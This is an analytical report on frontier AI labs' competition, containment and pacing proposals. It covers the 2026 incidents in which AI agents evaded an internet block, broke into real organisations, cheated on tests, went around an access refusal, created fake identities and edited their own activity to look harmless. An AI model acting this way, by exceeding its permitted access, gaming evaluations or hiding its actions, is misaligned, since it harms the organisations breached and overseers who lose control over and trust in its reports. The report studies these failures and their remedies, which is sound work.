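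OpenAI and Anthropic both weakened their safety frameworks once following them became burdensome. In 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released something dangerous. Ten months later Anthropic, which had set the original example, also adopted an exception for rivals, though nothing shows that it copied OpenAI. Frameworks like Anthropic's spread through the industry, but Anthropic's own policy dropped the promise to stop, which was its most demanding part.

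Later examples are harder to interpret. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026 and has since begun working with them, and the White House Accord asked for similar outside checks across the industry. But by then, the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had given every company a reason to accept such checks. Hours after Anthropic announced its November delay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people. Proposing a limit on future systems is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, so the proposal doesn't show that Anthropic's example changed what OpenAI does.

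Amodei acknowledges that the strategy also has a drawback. He thinks the race to the top works best when the company setting the example leads, but leading speeds up the whole field. Judging whether Anthropic has made AI safer on balance would require comparing the good practices it spread with the haste it caused, and nobody has measured either.

### The missing comparison

All of this evidence has the same limitation. Determining whether competition makes a developer discount safety requires knowing what it would have done without rivals, and no frontier developer has lacked rivals in recent years.

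Comparing one company at different times provides partial evidence. Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, after a year in which it earned about a third as much as OpenAI. It delayed its next model in November, when forecasts put its revenue well ahead of OpenAI's. That fits the idea that a developer can be more cautious when it is ahead. But in those nine months its models had also become more capable, some of them had broken into three organisations, and it had raised a great deal of money. Any of these changes could explain the delay just as well as its lead could.

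An experiment could include a group that Fernández Domingos and Han left out, in which players develop the technology alone for the same rewards. Comparing this group with players who face a rival would show how much competition adds to risk-taking when the stakes are a few pounds. Evaluators embedded in AI companies might provide better evidence of how competition affects real developers if they could read the discussions before each launch and record every test that staff shortened after a competitor's announcement.

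Even a complete record of that kind would describe only existing companies, which competition has shaped from the start. Competition brought them the investment that pays for their safety staff and the customers who complain when an agent misbehaves. A developer with no rivals might have spent another year on testing, or skipped it because its customers had nowhere else to go.

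## Does containment hold against capable agents?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past a block on internet access and broke into Hugging Face. Other agents also broke into real organisations that year, but testers had left their internet access on, by mistake or on purpose. The Hugging Face break-in is therefore the clearest test of whether containment holds, while the other incidents are better evidence of what agents do when nothing stops them.

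### The incidents of 2026

While OpenAI was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to their test. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol carried out most of the intrusion. Between 11 and 13 July, its agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. By 19 July, agents also had administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI noticed that day and disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July.

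The news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. In four of these runs, the models took credentials from one organisation and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its production data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

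Anthropic's three cases happened in or around test environments run by the security-testing firm Irregular, and so did incidents at Meta and Google. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had changed that company's internal systems. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after a newspaper report. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it hadn't needed to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked.

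In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, not taking a hacking test, when it broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. It obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government agency in charge rated the impact as low. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but didn't tell the agency until 10 September, in an email to a public inbox. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about unauthorised activity by its agents, though it still considered Hugging Face the most severe case.

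The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July. It had run a hacking challenge in a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created several fake identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert and has found no resulting harm.

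### Faulty limits or faulty aims?

One reading of these incidents is that the engineering failed and the remedy is better containment. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and that talk of AI going rogue can obscure the human decisions that made this possible. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) similarly called the misconfigurations unacceptable and pressed for federal testing standards and containment requirements.

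The other reading is that a well-aligned agent wouldn't have tried, so a working barrier would only have hidden the fault. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told the same magazine that developers have multibillion-dollar incentives to avoid building models that behave like this and "still can't do it".

Suppose an honest human tester had been in the agent's place, hired to attack a simulated company and told that nothing outside the simulation was reachable. The tester might well have attacked a real company by accident, but would have stopped on discovering the mistake.

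| Agent | Told to attack something? | Internet access | When the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Yes, but not Hugging Face | Blocked, but the agents got past the block | Some refused; others went on |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | Yes, in a simulation | Open by mistake | Went on |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Yes, in a simulation | Open by mistake | Concluded it was still simulated |
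| Anthropic's research model | Yes, in a simulation | Open by mistake | Stopped |
| Meta's model | It was in a hacking test | Open by mistake | Not disclosed |
| Google's Gemini | It was in a hacking test | Open by mistake | Stopped, after getting in |
| OpenAI's agent at Medicare | No | Needed for its research | Went around a refusal |
| AISI's test, mostly Mythos 5 | Yes, in a simulation | Open on purpose | Unclear what it took to be real |

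Anthropic's cases support the engineering reading at first. The models were told that they were in a simulation and that they had no internet access, and both statements were false. Anthropic also says its public safeguards, which weren't running, would have blocked what happened. It therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

That conclusion is convenient for Anthropic, and it fits some of the runs better than others. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the system it was attacking was real but didn't stop. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing its software on the real internet would be unacceptable, then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An honest tester wouldn't have accepted that argument, and Anthropic itself says the model's behaviour fell short. The research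 model, the newest of the three, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company before it realised the target was real and stopped.

Google's account is harder to classify. Google says that Gemini took the companies' sites to be part of the test, but also that it stopped itself each time. Both can be true if something changed Gemini's assessment partway through, and if so, its training deserves some credit. But if an agent stops only after entering a protected system, containment has already failed. Meta has disclosed too little to support either reading of the model's behaviour. The open connection was a human error, as NPR (2026) reported, but that doesn't explain what the model did with it.

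The Medicare incident is the strongest case for the alignment reading. Nobody had asked the agent to attack anything, no simulation could have confused it, and the portal had refused it access. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent acted like the billing agent that finds a password and uses it because the job isn't finished. Containment would also have been harder here, because an agent doing web research needs web access. Engineering still mattered, because the agent was running without a public model's safeguards and the portal was outdated.

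The AISI test shows what some agents try, but not whether a barrier holds, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and none tried to break out of its sandbox. AISI had misconfigured some of the tasks, so the agents wrongly concluded that only an out-of-scope method would work, and nobody had told them to leave real people alone. These are engineering faults, but in some runs an agent went out of scope even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. When somebody questioned its code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agent believed the situation was fictional.

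The Hugging Face breach supports both readings. OpenAI's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, weren't running on these tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, and that a team had seen an agent reach the internet as early as late May.

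OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents worked at getting past it. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Many agents kept going after they had the right answer because they misjudged how OpenAI would grade it. Attempts at this sort of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and the training had rewarded them. One agent stated in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm real systems, but stopped saying so after another agent told it to go ahead. Others read the same messages and refused to take part. All of them faced the same barrier, so it doesn't explain why they behaved differently. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

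On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a later case, in which no barrier failed. An agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspects the cause was training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. If so, an attempt to fix the model's behaviour created a new fault, so alignment training needs testing just as sandboxes do.

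### Multiplying the chances

Both readings fit into one formula. A harmful outcome requires an agent to attempt something harmful and the limits on it to fail, so

expected harm = number of tasks × chance of a harmful attempt × chance that the limits fail × damage per breach.

Suppose the supplier runs its billing agent on a million tasks a year, the agent attempts something harmful in 1 task out of 10,000, and the limits fail to stop 1 attempt in 100. On average, the agent makes 100 harmful attempts a year and one gets through. If each breach costs $10 million, the expected harm is $10 million a year.

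Better training that halves the number of attempts, from 100 to 50 a year, reduces the expected number of breaches from one to 0.5. Better limits that halve the share of attempts that succeed have the same effect, with attempts still at 100. Either change saves an average of $5 million a year. The formula favours neither containment nor alignment, so the supplier should compare the cost of each halving and how likely it is to work.

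Suppose a new barrier costs $2 million a year and is certain to halve the failures, while a new training method costs $1 million and has a 40% chance of halving the attempts. The barrier saves $5 million, or $3 million after its cost. The training saves $2 million on average, or $1 million after its cost, so the barrier should come first. If the training had a 90% chance of working, it would save $3.5 million after its cost and should come first instead. This example assumes that the supplier pays for the damage, but in practice much of it falls on others. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

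Some measures don't fit neatly into either containment or alignment research. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure. Running the model with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. In the example, that would reduce the attempts from 100 to one and the expected breaches to 0.01. This requires no new theory and no stronger sandbox, although OpenAI tested it only on the kind of task that had already gone wrong.

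Faster detection reduces the damage. OpenAI took almost three months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. By October it was monitoring models in training in real time, and it told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported. The attempts hadn't stopped, but a victim told within two days can fix the weakness much sooner.

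The formula gives only an average, which can mislead. If the 100 attempts in a year are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. But OpenAI's agents passed their discoveries on to each other, and copies of one model tend to find the same gaps even without sharing them. In the extreme case, the limits have a 99% chance of stopping all 100 attempts and a 1% chance of stopping none. The average is still one breach a year, but the supplier would see no breaches for decades and then 100 at once. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence for containment than it appears.

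### When a stronger model raises both chances

A more capable agent may find more opportunities to cheat and may also be better at defeating limits. Suppose each chance rises fivefold.

| Model and safeguards | Attempts per million tasks | Chance that the limits fail | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| Stronger model, nothing else changed | 500 | 1 in 20 | 25 |
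| Stronger model, better limits | 500 | 1 in 100 | 5 |
| Stronger model, better training | 100 | 1 in 20 | 5 |
| Stronger model, both | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| Stronger model that no limit stops | 500 | 1 in 1 | 500 |

Harm rises twenty-fivefold because the two increases multiply. Halving either chance still halves the harm, but it now prevents 12.5 breaches instead of 0.5, so both kinds of work deserve far more money than before. Restoring only the limits or only the behaviour to its former level leaves five times the original harm. To get back to one breach with containment alone, the supplier would need limits that fail against 1 attempt in 500, making them five times as reliable as the old ones against a more capable agent.

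The last row shows the situation that supporters of alignment research fear. If engineers cannot lower the chance that the limits fail, they can only reduce the number of attempts, the number of tasks or the damage from each breach. But customers tend to give a more capable agent more work and more access. With ten times as many tasks, the 25 breaches become 250.

It is uncertain whether stronger models make more attempts. Anthropic's newest model behaved best of its three, which gives some reason for hope, though Anthropic warns that the comparison wasn't controlled. If training cut the stronger model's attempts to 20 per million tasks, the expected number of breaches would fall back to one, even with the weaker limits.

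AISI's figures are less encouraging. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's. That is 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of Sol's 35 (3%). The remaining five models had no such runs out of 44, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate as high as 7%. Some agents also reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. And the agents were told to hack and had an open internet connection, so the 21% rate shouldn't be used to predict how often the billing agent's tasks would end in an attack.

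Anthropic's 6 runs out of 141,006 and AISI's 10 out of 122 measure different things. AISI had removed the barrier, so its figure is close to a rate of attempts. Anthropic's figure is a rate of breaches, which depends on both how the models behaved and how many of those runs had an open connection.

### What would settle it

Outside testers could first check whether containment holds by ordering the most capable agents to break out. If 300 attempts all failed, the testers could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such attempts would succeed. The attempts would have to vary, since repeating one method 300 times wouldn't reveal much, and the result wouldn't apply to stronger models.

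So far, outsiders have mostly investigated after a breach. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and the research group Redwood published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the warning signs in May and June. Anthropic and AISI were arranging METR reviews of their own incidents, and Anthropic's plan included access to all transcripts.

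Measuring the chance that an agent attempts something harmful takes far more work. Confirming that this chance is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tasks without a single harmful attempt, and the tasks would have to resemble ordinary work. An agent may behave better than usual when it recognises a test, and it may behave worse when it mistakes the real world for a test, as Mythos 5 did.

Developers already hold much of the relevant data. OpenAI is searching roughly 50 petabytes of records, which costs more than $500,000 a day. Its review spans billions of runs, but comparing that total with the 100 affected organisations doesn't show how rare such incidents are. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many of those runs could reach the internet and how many attempts a barrier stopped. Assessing the alignment reading requires a count of failed attempts, which harm nobody and which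 companies have little reason to announce.

Public disclosures rarely contain such figures. Manifold Security, which sells protection for AI systems, has collected 59 reported cases of agents taking harmful actions their operators didn't intend. Only 24% of the reports fully explained the cause, and only 12% gave the exact model and version, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The median company took 70 days to disclose the incident. Outsiders can't tell whether newer models are doing better if reports don't name the model.

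The most useful evidence would come from repeating both measurements on each new model before release, under the same conditions. Additional funding should go to containment if the limits kept holding while training did little to reduce attempts, and to alignment if the limits failed more often with every model while training steadily reduced attempts. If attempts and failures both became more likely whatever developers spent, the remaining ways to reduce the harm would be to give agents less to do or to build stronger ones more slowly.

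## Can rivals slow down together?

A developer that slows its work on stronger agents risks losing customers to a faster rival. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh argue that two firms that care only about profit might still both slow down without a government making them, if the danger is large enough and neither firm can hide its progress for long.

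### Two firms and a safety level

In the model, each firm chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (full speed), and can change it at any moment. The frontier is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. Safety, which could mean the state of alignment research or how well institutions are prepared, advances at a fixed rate *g* that is slower than full speed. A disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the safety level. It permanently ends both firms' profits, even if only one firm has passed that level.

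Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profit by 30% (*α*) and lowers its rival's by 20% (*β*), and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both pace themselves to stay level with safety, profits grow by 5%. Racing together is worth an extra 5% a year, so both firms are better off pacing if the yearly risk of disaster above the safety level is more than 5%. But a firm that drops to half speed while its rival keeps racing gives up half of its 30%, or 15% a year. These are the model's two cutoffs, when the risk is constant above the safety level:

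(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) = 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 5%

(1 − *g*)*α* = 0.5 × 0.30 = 15%

If the risk is below 5%, the firms can't sustain permanent pacing, because each does better by racing whatever its rival does. Above 15%, a firm with a small lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will, since nobody is in danger until the rival catches up. Between 5% and 15%, each firm will race if it expects the other to race, but may be willing to pace if it expects the other to pace.

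A threat can keep both firms pacing in that middle range. Each paces as long as the other does, and if either breaks away, both race forever. The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. If the risk is 10% and firms discount future profit by 15% a year, pacing is worth 10 years of current profit and racing only 6.7. A firm that breaks away gains a lead but ends up in the less valuable race.

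| Yearly risk above the safety level | Value of pacing, in years of current profit | Value of racing | Longest pause that level firms would accept while safety catches up | Longest time firms can hide progress before pacing breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10 | 11.1 | None | Pacing never holds |
| 6% | 10 | 9.1 | 11 months | 1 year |
| 10% | 10 | 6.7 | 3.2 years | 5.8 years |
| 20% | 10 | 4 | 5.2 years | No limit |

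The pause matters if the firms are already past the safety level when they decide to cooperate, because they then have to stop completely and remain exposed to the danger until safety catches up. With a 6% risk, they would rather keep racing than wait more than 11 months.

The last column comes from a version of the model in which a firm sees its rival's new capability only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys it. A firm that secretly races for a year builds a lead worth six months of full-speed work. Its rival then starts racing too, but never closes the gap. With a 6% risk, secret racing is worthwhile if the firm can hide its progress for more than about a year. At 5.5%, six months is enough. Concealment therefore does the most damage when firms think the risk is only slightly too high to justify racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by making unreleased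 models visible earlier.

Faster safety research also helps. If it advanced at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 6%, because the firms would lose less growth by pacing.

The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because its firms count only their own lost profits, while chief executives presumably also care about human survival. It is too optimistic in others, because there are more than two frontier developers and none of them can directly observe the current safety level. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is "very difficult" to learn much from a test about how an AI model behaves elsewhere, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Two companies could therefore each sincerely believe they were pacing development when both were already well into dangerous territory.

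### What the companies have promised

The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, asks the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. It had 1,386 signatories by mid-September. The letter commits no company to anything, but when each firm does what it expects its rival to do, it may help a little for every chief executive to know that her rivals' staff also want to slow down.

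Amodei proposed three steps in September. Frontier companies would first give embedded evaluators employee-like access, which he called the key to verifying any promise about pace. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *AI Pacing Agreements* that the limits in the second step could apply to the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. The firm also describes a possible checkpoint where a model that could exploit software weaknesses at a certain rate would have to pass alignment tests before its developer went further.

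Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the plan within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Altman went furthest, writing "we will do the same" about embedded evaluators (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

The White House Accord followed at the end of September. NPR reported that it includes an outside auditor and a pledge to monitor what models can do and whether they follow human intentions and values. But it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race.

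In November, Amodei named five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent fully self-improving AI, and pacing the frontier. Some companies already follow the first three to some extent. The last two would limit how fast companies could develop AI. He also praised the White House for setting up an incident hotline with China. A hotline may stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it doesn't commit either government to a pace of development, and a country could secretly develop a much stronger model without having an incident to report.

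| Measure | Who is bound | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Six METR staff | A critical public report |
| OpenAI's pledge to match them | OpenAI | No plan published by mid-October | Criticism |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | An outside auditor and a board committee | No penalty |
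| Anthropic's 14-day wait for new models | Anthropic | Anthropic; METR may be able to see | Criticism |
| Amodei's proposed law | Frontier developers | Embedded evaluators and a public agency | Whatever Congress decides |
| US–China hotline | Neither country, as far as pace is concerned | Nobody, for pace | Nothing, for pace |

None of the measures already in place penalizes a company for speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals could still slow down together without such a penalty, because a company that speeds up is punished by its rival's response. This requires the rival to see that the company has sped up.

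### Six evaluators in the building

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the most advanced attempt to let outsiders see inside an AI company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can insist on narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly disagree with those redactions.

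Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons section of a risk report.

Negotiations over publication were difficult. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve full reports. The companies mainly feared that an evaluator might carry trade secrets to a rival. One measure under discussion was having company staff watch the evaluators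 at work.

Checking whether a rival has slowed down can require information that the rival wants to keep secret. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic counts details of training and computing power as commercial secrets. Those details would also show OpenAI or Google whether Anthropic was secretly speeding up. An evaluator could avoid this conflict by confirming only that a company had kept a particular promise, such as waiting two weeks before using a new model in research. This would work only if the companies had first made promises specific enough to check, and if each had an evaluator that the others trusted.

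OpenAI had not presented its own plan by mid-October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. As long as only one company is open to inspection, its rivals know more about its pace than it knows about theirs.

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf doesn't think AI companies should design their own oversight. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he discusses Amodei's comparison of evaluators at AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. He argues that banks accept supervisors because governments require them and can impose heavy fines, whereas an evaluator at an AI company depends on the company's goodwill. Karpf also asks who pays the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators paid that much by people invested in the company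 wouldn't be independent, he argues, and those paid a fifth as much would eventually apply for a job there. He expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

Karpf wrote this a month before Anthropic published the terms, which address part of his criticism. METR takes no money from AI companies and can publish without permission. But Anthropic still chose its evaluator, and better publication rights don't reduce the difference in pay. His main point also holds, because no law would prevent Anthropic from ending the arrangement if METR's findings became too damaging.

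Mowshowitz is more sympathetic to the plan but doubts it has enough force. He considers the promise of employee-like access excellent, but thinks it "has not entirely survived contact with reality" because the companies have intellectual property to hide. He also thinks a company could probably write a misleading risk report that satisfied the law, and says Anthropic already prepares one safety framework for California's SB 53 and another that it actually uses. The big developers already test their models before release, so a law that only required tests would change little unless somebody could act on a bad result.

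Both criticisms imply the need for a public authority with the power to punish, though not everyone trusts such an authority more than they trust the companies. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off.

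### A speed limit of 14 days

Amodei's most specific proposal concerns AI that helps to build its successor. In September he suggested a limit on the speed of this process as a topic for global talks, and by November he wanted Congress to pass one. After a company trained a new frontier model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the model to develop the next, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares the limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study each model before it influenced another.

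Suppose a developer finishes training a new billing agent on 1 March. Under a 60-day rule, the agent couldn't work on its successor until 30 April. Engineers could spend March looking for runs in which it used someone else's password, and could find the cause before the agent began writing code or grading answers for the next model. They could also keep developing the next model with the old agent's help, so the rule would delay progress by less than 60 days.

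Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait "as an experiment" and exempted safety work from it. The mathematician Olle Häggström found this hard to take seriously. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) changes the reduced speed from 50 km/h to 85.

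Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Over six generations, Anthropic's 14-day wait would add up to 12 weeks, and the legal version's wait of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. The longer delay is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. By Amodei's reckoning, the legal version might therefore achieve something substantial, while Anthropic's could do little more than show that a company can operate under such a rule.

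The difference has a commercial explanation. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can wait 14 days and keep most of its lead, but it could lose all of it during a 90-day wait that applied to no one else.

Rivals have so far given Anthropic little reason to expect them to slow down too. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although Hassabis had endorsed a version of pacing in September. Google had never agreed to a limit, and it may have trained those models before September. This illustrates the problem of hidden progress, because a launch shows how fast a company was moving months earlier. Anthropic therefore can't tell from Google's launches whether Google has slowed down since.

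### When an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Companies that agree to slow down together may also face legal challenges under competition law. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in California for allegedly making such an agreement. They argue that subscribers would get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking 'safer AI'* compares the case to four carmakers. In its example, each carmaker is free to add a safety feature before launching its next car, but the four are not allowed to agree to stop building faster cars for several years.

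The plaintiffs are relying on the Sherman Act, which forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably. American courts judge most collaborations by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, but they treat some agreements as automatically illegal, including those between rivals simply to produce less. Holland & Knight think a court could put a pacing agreement in that category, and a safety argument would then probably not save it. Companies that jointly fund safety research and set their own timetables face far less legal risk than companies that promise each other to develop capabilities more slowly.

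The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model never make an agreement. Each watches the other and responds, which real companies could also try to do. But real companies need some way to learn that their rivals will respond in kind, and even public statements can create legal trouble. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the antitrust complaint relies on what the companies said in public, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver. Altman had replied that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption before it started work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Starting without an exemption is safe for bringing in evaluators, which a company can hire by itself, but much riskier for joint limits on speed.

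Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competitors discuss such limits. A waiver that covered only discussion would leave them legally exposed once they acted on it. A useful waiver would have to let them set a common limit on something measurable, such as computing power or the wait before a new model assists research, and share enough about unreleased models to check that everyone was complying. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the punishment is a return to racing, which is ordinary competition, so the waiver would not have to let companies fine each other. It would also have to exclude agreements about prices and customers, and protect the companies from private lawsuits. Companies can already seek reassurance through a Justice Department letter saying that it doesn't intend to sue, but that wouldn't stop subscribers from suing.

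Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the enforcement agencies (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). One said industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that keep competitors out. Another doubted that courts are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition, given an earlier Supreme Court decision about engineers. The French developer Mistral has similarly complained that some established companies want rules that favour them.

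The companies nevertheless asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The president has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, so his administration looks unlikely to grant the exemption.

A law that imposed the same waiting period on every developer would avoid most of this difficulty, since companies that obey a law aren't making a deal with each other. Amodei's November proposal is therefore legally simpler than his September one, but it depends on Congress. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts, who opposed an exemption, also favoured regulation in advance, but on the grounds that the major developers had already shown that they lack the incentives to keep AI safe.

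### What the time would be for

Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. In a real pause, it advances only if somebody works on it. A developer could comply with a six-week delay but spend the time building a better sales tool, which would not make anyone safer.

Amodei wrote in September that pacing would give developers time to improve their operations, align their models, understand what happens inside them and test them for longer, according to The Indian Express. He also wants the public to have time to decide how society should use AI. The introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should We Pace AI Self Improvement* includes another use of the time, improving security at biological laboratories, which no AI company could do by itself.

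In a six-week delay, a company can fix known security weaknesses and better protect a new model's weights, which is partly why Anthropic is delaying now. It can also retrain a model to reduce faults it already knows how to measure. It can't expect to find out why a much more capable successor would keep its aims, and an agency can't write its rules in that time. Companies will therefore use short delays mainly for containment and fixing known faults, even if they think alignment theory matters more.

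With one or two extra years, developers could do any of the three kinds of work, but they would have to choose among them. An evaluator could check that choice more easily than whether a model was aligned. It could report how many engineers had moved to safety work and how much computing power they were using. If a pacing agreement didn't specify how to use the extra time, each company could spend it catching up with the others in some area the limit didn't cover.

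Rule-making deserves priority in the first few months because it can create more time. If companies and governments used those months to work out how to verify each other's pace, a later promise to slow down for a year would be easier to believe. Even successful alignment research can't do that, and neither can a better sandbox. But the agents already on sale will keep working during those months, using any passwords they can find, so their developers can't put off containment until the verification is ready.
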